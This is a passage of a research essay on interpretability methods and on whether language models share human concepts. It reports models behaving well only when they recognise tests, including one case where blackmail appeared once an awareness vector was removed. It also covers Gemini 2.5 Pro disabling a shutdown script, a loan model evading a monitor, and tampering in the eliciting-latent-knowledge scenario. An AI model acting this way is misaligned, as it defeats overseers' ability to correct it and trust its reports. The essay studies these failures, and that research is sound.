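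In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 language models which of two things was more like a third. Each model made 35,000 choices about 128 objects. Larger models tended to agree more with people (a correlation of 0.45), but size made no separate contribution once the researchers accounted for other differences between the models. The best predictor of agreement was whether developers had trained a model to follow instructions, as it was when the study was repeated with 213 emotion words. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models that score much lower on standard tests. These results are based on the models' answers, however, and their activations might be arranged differently.

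The kind of information a model receives also seems to matter. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. According to *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well except on ratings about the senses and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its training on images. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024) found 66 interpretable dimensions behind models' odd-one-out choices. These dimensions were similar but not identical to the human ones.

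Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested most directly whether the concepts that networks share are also human ones, in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They described each of 162 vision models with 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. People found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4% of the most shared. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

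This supports the idea that networks tend to share the concepts people find meaningful. But neither a model's size nor its accuracy predicted how much it shared with the other models, so the study gives no evidence that networks converge as they improve. The less shared dimensions also contributed as much to each model's similarities as the more shared ones. The models may resemble people partly because people chose which models to build, and most of the 162 were suited to tasks that people find useful.

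### What happens beyond human ability?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the gap between machine and human concepts may have narrowed only because machines were approaching human ability. They expect it to widen again as machines do things that people cannot. Their argument answers those who expect scale to close the gap, who can point to language models' progress from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and computer programs. They also note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's response, for reasons nobody can yet explain.

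Exceeding human ability doesn't always require new concepts. A calculator multiplies larger numbers than anyone can in their head, but it is still multiplying. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions also seem to have learned some of the ideas behind its better play. Hewitt and colleagues have a stronger case when they deny that convergence is automatic. Even if the Platonic hypothesis is true, it predicts that networks will converge on an accurate model of reality, not on human concepts. As networks keep improving that model, their representations could become more similar to people's for a while and then less similar.

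According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah conjectured that models develop clearer concepts as they become more powerful, after an initial stage of confusion. Very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. More powerful models have clearer concepts, and Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. Around human level, the concepts would remain clear but become increasingly alien. Hubinger warns that this is an interpretation of Olah's views, and adds that people with enough help from AI might still be able to follow the alien concepts.

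A proper test would apply the same methods to a series of increasingly strong networks, from well below human ability to well above it. The study that found human chess concepts fading in a network's deeper layers compared layers within one network, so it provides little evidence about what happens as networks improve. The results from the 162 vision models cannot settle the later part of the conjecture either, because recognising everyday objects gives a network little opportunity to go beyond human concepts.

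### Agreement about objects and agreement about minds

Two networks can agree with each other but not with people. For example, if both give "round" double weight, they will always make the same choice about the apple, the ball and the banana, but most people will choose differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity measures cannot establish what a representation is about, which is the same problem as in the example of the basketballs and the colour orange.

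Agreement with human similarity judgements is weak evidence that a network's own processing follows psychological categories. Studdiford and colleagues found notably high agreement with people in fastText, a set of static word vectors that contains nothing that could function as attention or fear. A network could likewise place "terror" close to "fear" and far from "joy", as people do, without containing any state that functions as fear.

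Two networks can also match the same psychological category without having similar representations. Both could have a state that directs their processing towards threats, but arrange everything else so differently that they score poorly on every measure of similarity.

The arguments for convergence are strongest for objects. Trees and cups affect photographs, descriptions and people's behaviour, so many learners have evidence about the same things and reasons to summarise them in similar ways. Language models can also learn about human emotions from text. The arguments are weaker for the models' own internal states, because few texts describe them and most of what the models have read about inner states was written to describe human ones.

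Models may still develop concepts for their own states if these help with their tasks. For example, a model might track how close a conversation is to the longest text it can process. Several models could develop this concept independently because they all have such a limit, and people could easily understand it. It isn't a human mental state, but a researcher who searched the activations for human concepts might well mislabel it as "fatigue".

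## Which vocabulary should interpretability researchers use?

A researcher who finds a feature that tracks the length of a conversation and calls it "fatigue" is mislabeling it by applying a psychological concept she already had. To reduce that risk, researchers can derive their categories from the network, coin new words for what they find, or describe only what a model does, though each strategy can fail in its own way.

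| Starting point | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human concepts | Examples labelled with a familiar word | A probe or steering vector for that word | Researchers find what they looked for and miss the rest |
| The network's activations | Many activations, without labels | Thousands of candidate features | The features may reflect the method, and people still have to name them |
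| New words | Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | A word that makes the model give the preferred kind | People can use the word without understanding it |
| Behaviour | The same model in varied situations | A record of what it does in each | The model may act differently in a situation nobody tried |

### Starting from human concepts

The quickest method is to choose a concept, write examples with and without it, and compare the activations, much as the Anthropic team did for emotions. The result concerns something people already care about, and it can be useful even when nobody fully understands it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, describes a case from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour in the usual tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at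 recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone, so it is unclear which of these vectors should be called "awareness".

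Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers accept familiar labels too easily because they want to find human-like concepts. In 2017, OpenAI reported a single unit whose activity matched how positive or negative a text was, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would instead call what such a unit represents "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

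### Letting the network supply the units

Sparse autoencoders, which Wang and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment, need no labelled examples. Each one learns to rebuild another network's activations from a list of features. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper that uses the method, gives the standard formulas:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation and f lists the strength of each feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. There are usually more features than numbers in x. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise:

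‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, with weight λ.

The earlier example of superposition used three directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Strengths of (1, 0, 0) rebuild the activation (1, 0) exactly, but so do strengths of (2, 1, 1). If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first set and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the description that uses one feature. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly inaccurate. Strengths of (0.95, 0, 0) leave an error of 0.0025 but reduce the penalty to 0.095. The total is 0.0975, lower than the exact answer's 0.1, so training favours the inexact one.

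People still have to find out what the features mean. Usually a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and suggests a description, which researchers test by using it to predict the feature's activity on other text. The features therefore end up described in human vocabulary. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists further problems that appear as autoencoders get larger. One feature can split into several, or a specific feature can absorb part of a general one. If a feature for animals does not activate on dogs because dogs have their own feature, the label "animals" is wrong in a way that is easy to miss. As with the domains that Beam and colleagues drew from brain scans, the list of features depends partly on the number researchers ask for.

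Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, they compared trained autoencoders with versions in which either the features' directions or their patterns of activity were fixed at random. The trained versions scored 0.90 for interpretability and the random ones 0.87. The scores for probing were 0.72 and 0.69, and for editing the model's behaviour 0.72 and 0.73. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units.

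Tests of whether sparse autoencoder features are useful have had mixed results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes using these features did not consistently beat simpler methods. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that the features beat ordinary probes on most of its tasks. Google DeepMind's team, which had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, expected probes built on them to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

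Sparse autoencoders have done better at finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers studying why models make things up came across features that are active on people and places the model can recall facts about. Steering with these features made a model invent answers where it would normally reply that it didn't know, or reply that it didn't know the answers to easy questions. Google DeepMind concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for such discoveries, but that researchers who already know which concept they want to study should build a dataset for that concept.

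### Coining new words

Hewitt and colleagues suggest giving unfamiliar concepts new names, or neologisms, that are general enough to use often but specific enough to be informative. They prefer these to long descriptions in ordinary English because conversation would be very slow if we had to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we could not easily form words like "houseboat".

A language model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, the list of numbers that the first layer receives. The researchers add a token for a new word to this table, use the word in ordinary prompts, and collect pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They then train only the new token's embedding, until the word makes the preferred answers more likely. Because the model's other weights stay fixed, it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

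In one experiment, researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Google's Gemma model never met the requested length when the request used "ensure", but often did when it used the new word.

The researchers tested another new word, for requesting varied answers, on a game in which the model guesses a number from 1 to 9. With random guesses, the chance of finding the number is 69% after 10 guesses and over 99% after 40. Without the new word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% after 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

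The researchers used both of these words to teach the model a human concept. To learn a concept from the model, they had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good" in this sense, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the answers Gemma scored lowest, so the new word did reflect something about how it scores answers. The effect was modest, though, with Gemma giving its "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

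In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, a new word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. They also asked Gemma what the words meant, and it gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Strangely, asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

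The main objection to neologisms is that people can use a word without understanding the concept behind it. Hewitt and colleagues concede this in their first paper. Anyone can now type "lack" to get a shorter answer, for example, but that doesn't explain why the two models treat it as a request for brevity. Extra training may help a model learn a new word, but people need their own way to learn it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, for instance, Africa and Holmes (2026) also train a model to recognise and compare examples of a new word.

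Most of these experiments also began with a concept that people already had. One exception, in the follow-up, was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a quality that is hard to describe. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. But researchers who use this word can request the quality without knowing what it consists of. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned more, since they could apply some of its unnamed ideas to new positions themselves.

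### Starting from behaviour

Like Krakauer and colleagues in neuroscience, Friedman and Duede want researchers to study behaviour carefully before they turn to internal states. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations and propose varying its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much earlier text it can see. They also ask for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

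Friedman and Duede give the example of a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for opinions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result, and start watching long conversations more closely, without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

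They accept that a finding in one setting may not hold in another, and they regard slow progress as proper caution. This approach is reasonable for a travel-booking assistant, because its developers can test it in most of the situations it will face. It is less satisfactory for a danger that would appear only in a situation too risky to set up as a test.

Google DeepMind's team also judges its work by practical results, but it will use any method, including those that don't examine a model's internals. It gave up the aim of fully reverse-engineering networks and now chooses a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction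 took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team ruled out self-preservation as the explanation without examining the model's activations.

The team admits that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss any model that lies without writing such a statement. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that the pragmatic approach discourages basic science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Others reply that most progress comes in small steps. The approach still depends on a choice of concepts, because someone has to define lying before a proxy task can measure it.

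### The hard case of deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. To label an example, researchers have to know both what the model believes and what it is trying to do. To test a detector, they need many confidently labelled examples of both deception and honesty, which Smith and colleagues argue nobody has yet.

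One difficulty is telling a strategy from a habit. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. If a model is trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice, its behaviour is probably more like a habit than a strategy.

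Role-play also makes it difficult to judge whether a model is being dishonest. MASK, a test of honesty in language models, includes a prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, then assured the President that every document was safe. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but the model seems to have been writing fiction. When researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

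In another case, a user asked Gemma 3 to answer a biology question with a single letter and said that the right answer would help to build a weapon. The model often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, which a determined deceiver would not do.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when told it could stop role-playing. But when told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, in which case its claim to be Qwen was honest.

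We can often work out an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a fair idea of what it wants. A hungry dog that jumps up at a table probably believes there is food on it. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its aims. In an ordinary conversation, we also have no actions to compare with its words, though an agent that edits files may do one thing and report another.

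The available workarounds do not remove these problems. Cooney and colleagues found that researchers who look for lies in general, or who train a known belief into a model, still have to check what the model believes. Researchers could use the model's written reasoning to label examples, but a detector that did well on these examples might recognise only deception that is explicit in the reasoning. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents on realistic tasks, where actions provide evidence, although those actions often have several possible explanations.

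Even with perfect labels, there may be no shared internal pattern to detect. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but nothing in the program has to represent the concept, because the search can produce each one separately. Deception could likewise be a real pattern in a model's behavior without being a feature of its activations.

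### Reporting what a person would believe

A detector can also go wrong when the question is only about the outside world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video people like. One plan might let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be in place. To predict that video, the system must take the tampering into account. The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, an added part that uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

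"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator would convert what the system represents into human terms. A human simulator would work out what a person watching the video would believe. People can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases the two reporters give the same answers. But when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

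Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples, a perfect simulator will match all 1,000 labels and a perfect translator will match only 990, so training will favour the simulator.

Translation can be difficult because the system may not divide the world as people do, a problem called ontology mismatch. In work produced by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues give an easy case in which the system records what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. A reporter can find the diamond's coordinates and check which of these places contains them. There may be no such simple rule if the system's categories cut across human ones. *ARC's first technical report* calls this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty.

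One suggested remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a simulator ignores much of that state. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a simulator could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers that a person would find possible. Christiano and colleagues look for any failure that could happen, however unlikely, so their argument doesn't show that real systems will produce human simulators.

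Starting from human concepts has a weakness. A truth probe is trained on sentences that people have labelled true or false. It can score perfectly on those sentences and still follow human opinion where people are wrong, which is where a probe would be most useful. Sparse autoencoders do not learn from human labels, but people name their features by looking at examples they understand, so the naming can introduce the same mistake.

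### When a safety claim needs a psychological concept

Many safety claims don't need psychological terms. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications with rewards that favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It is unclear whether the model was trying to fool the monitor or had only picked up a habit. An auditor could still measure the unfair treatment by changing the nationality on otherwise identical applications. Developers can also measure flattery and train a model to do less of it.

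Researchers need more than a description of behaviour when they make claims about situations that nobody can test, especially if the model may be behaving well because of the test. They can report that a model did nothing harmful in 10,000 tests by describing its behaviour, but whether it will do nothing harmful when it is sure that nobody is watching also depends on what it takes its situation to be and what it is aiming for. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's record of 0% in tests was little evidence of how it would act without signs of a test.

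The concept doesn't have to be an everyday one, and something like Chalmers's refined attitudes might serve better. But it should lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. If a model "knows it is being tested", making the test more realistic should change its behavior in much the same way as subtracting the vector does, while rewording the test without making it more realistic should change very little. If those predictions fail, researchers should make only the narrower claim that subtracting the vector raised the rate of misconduct from 0% to 8% in a particular set of tests.
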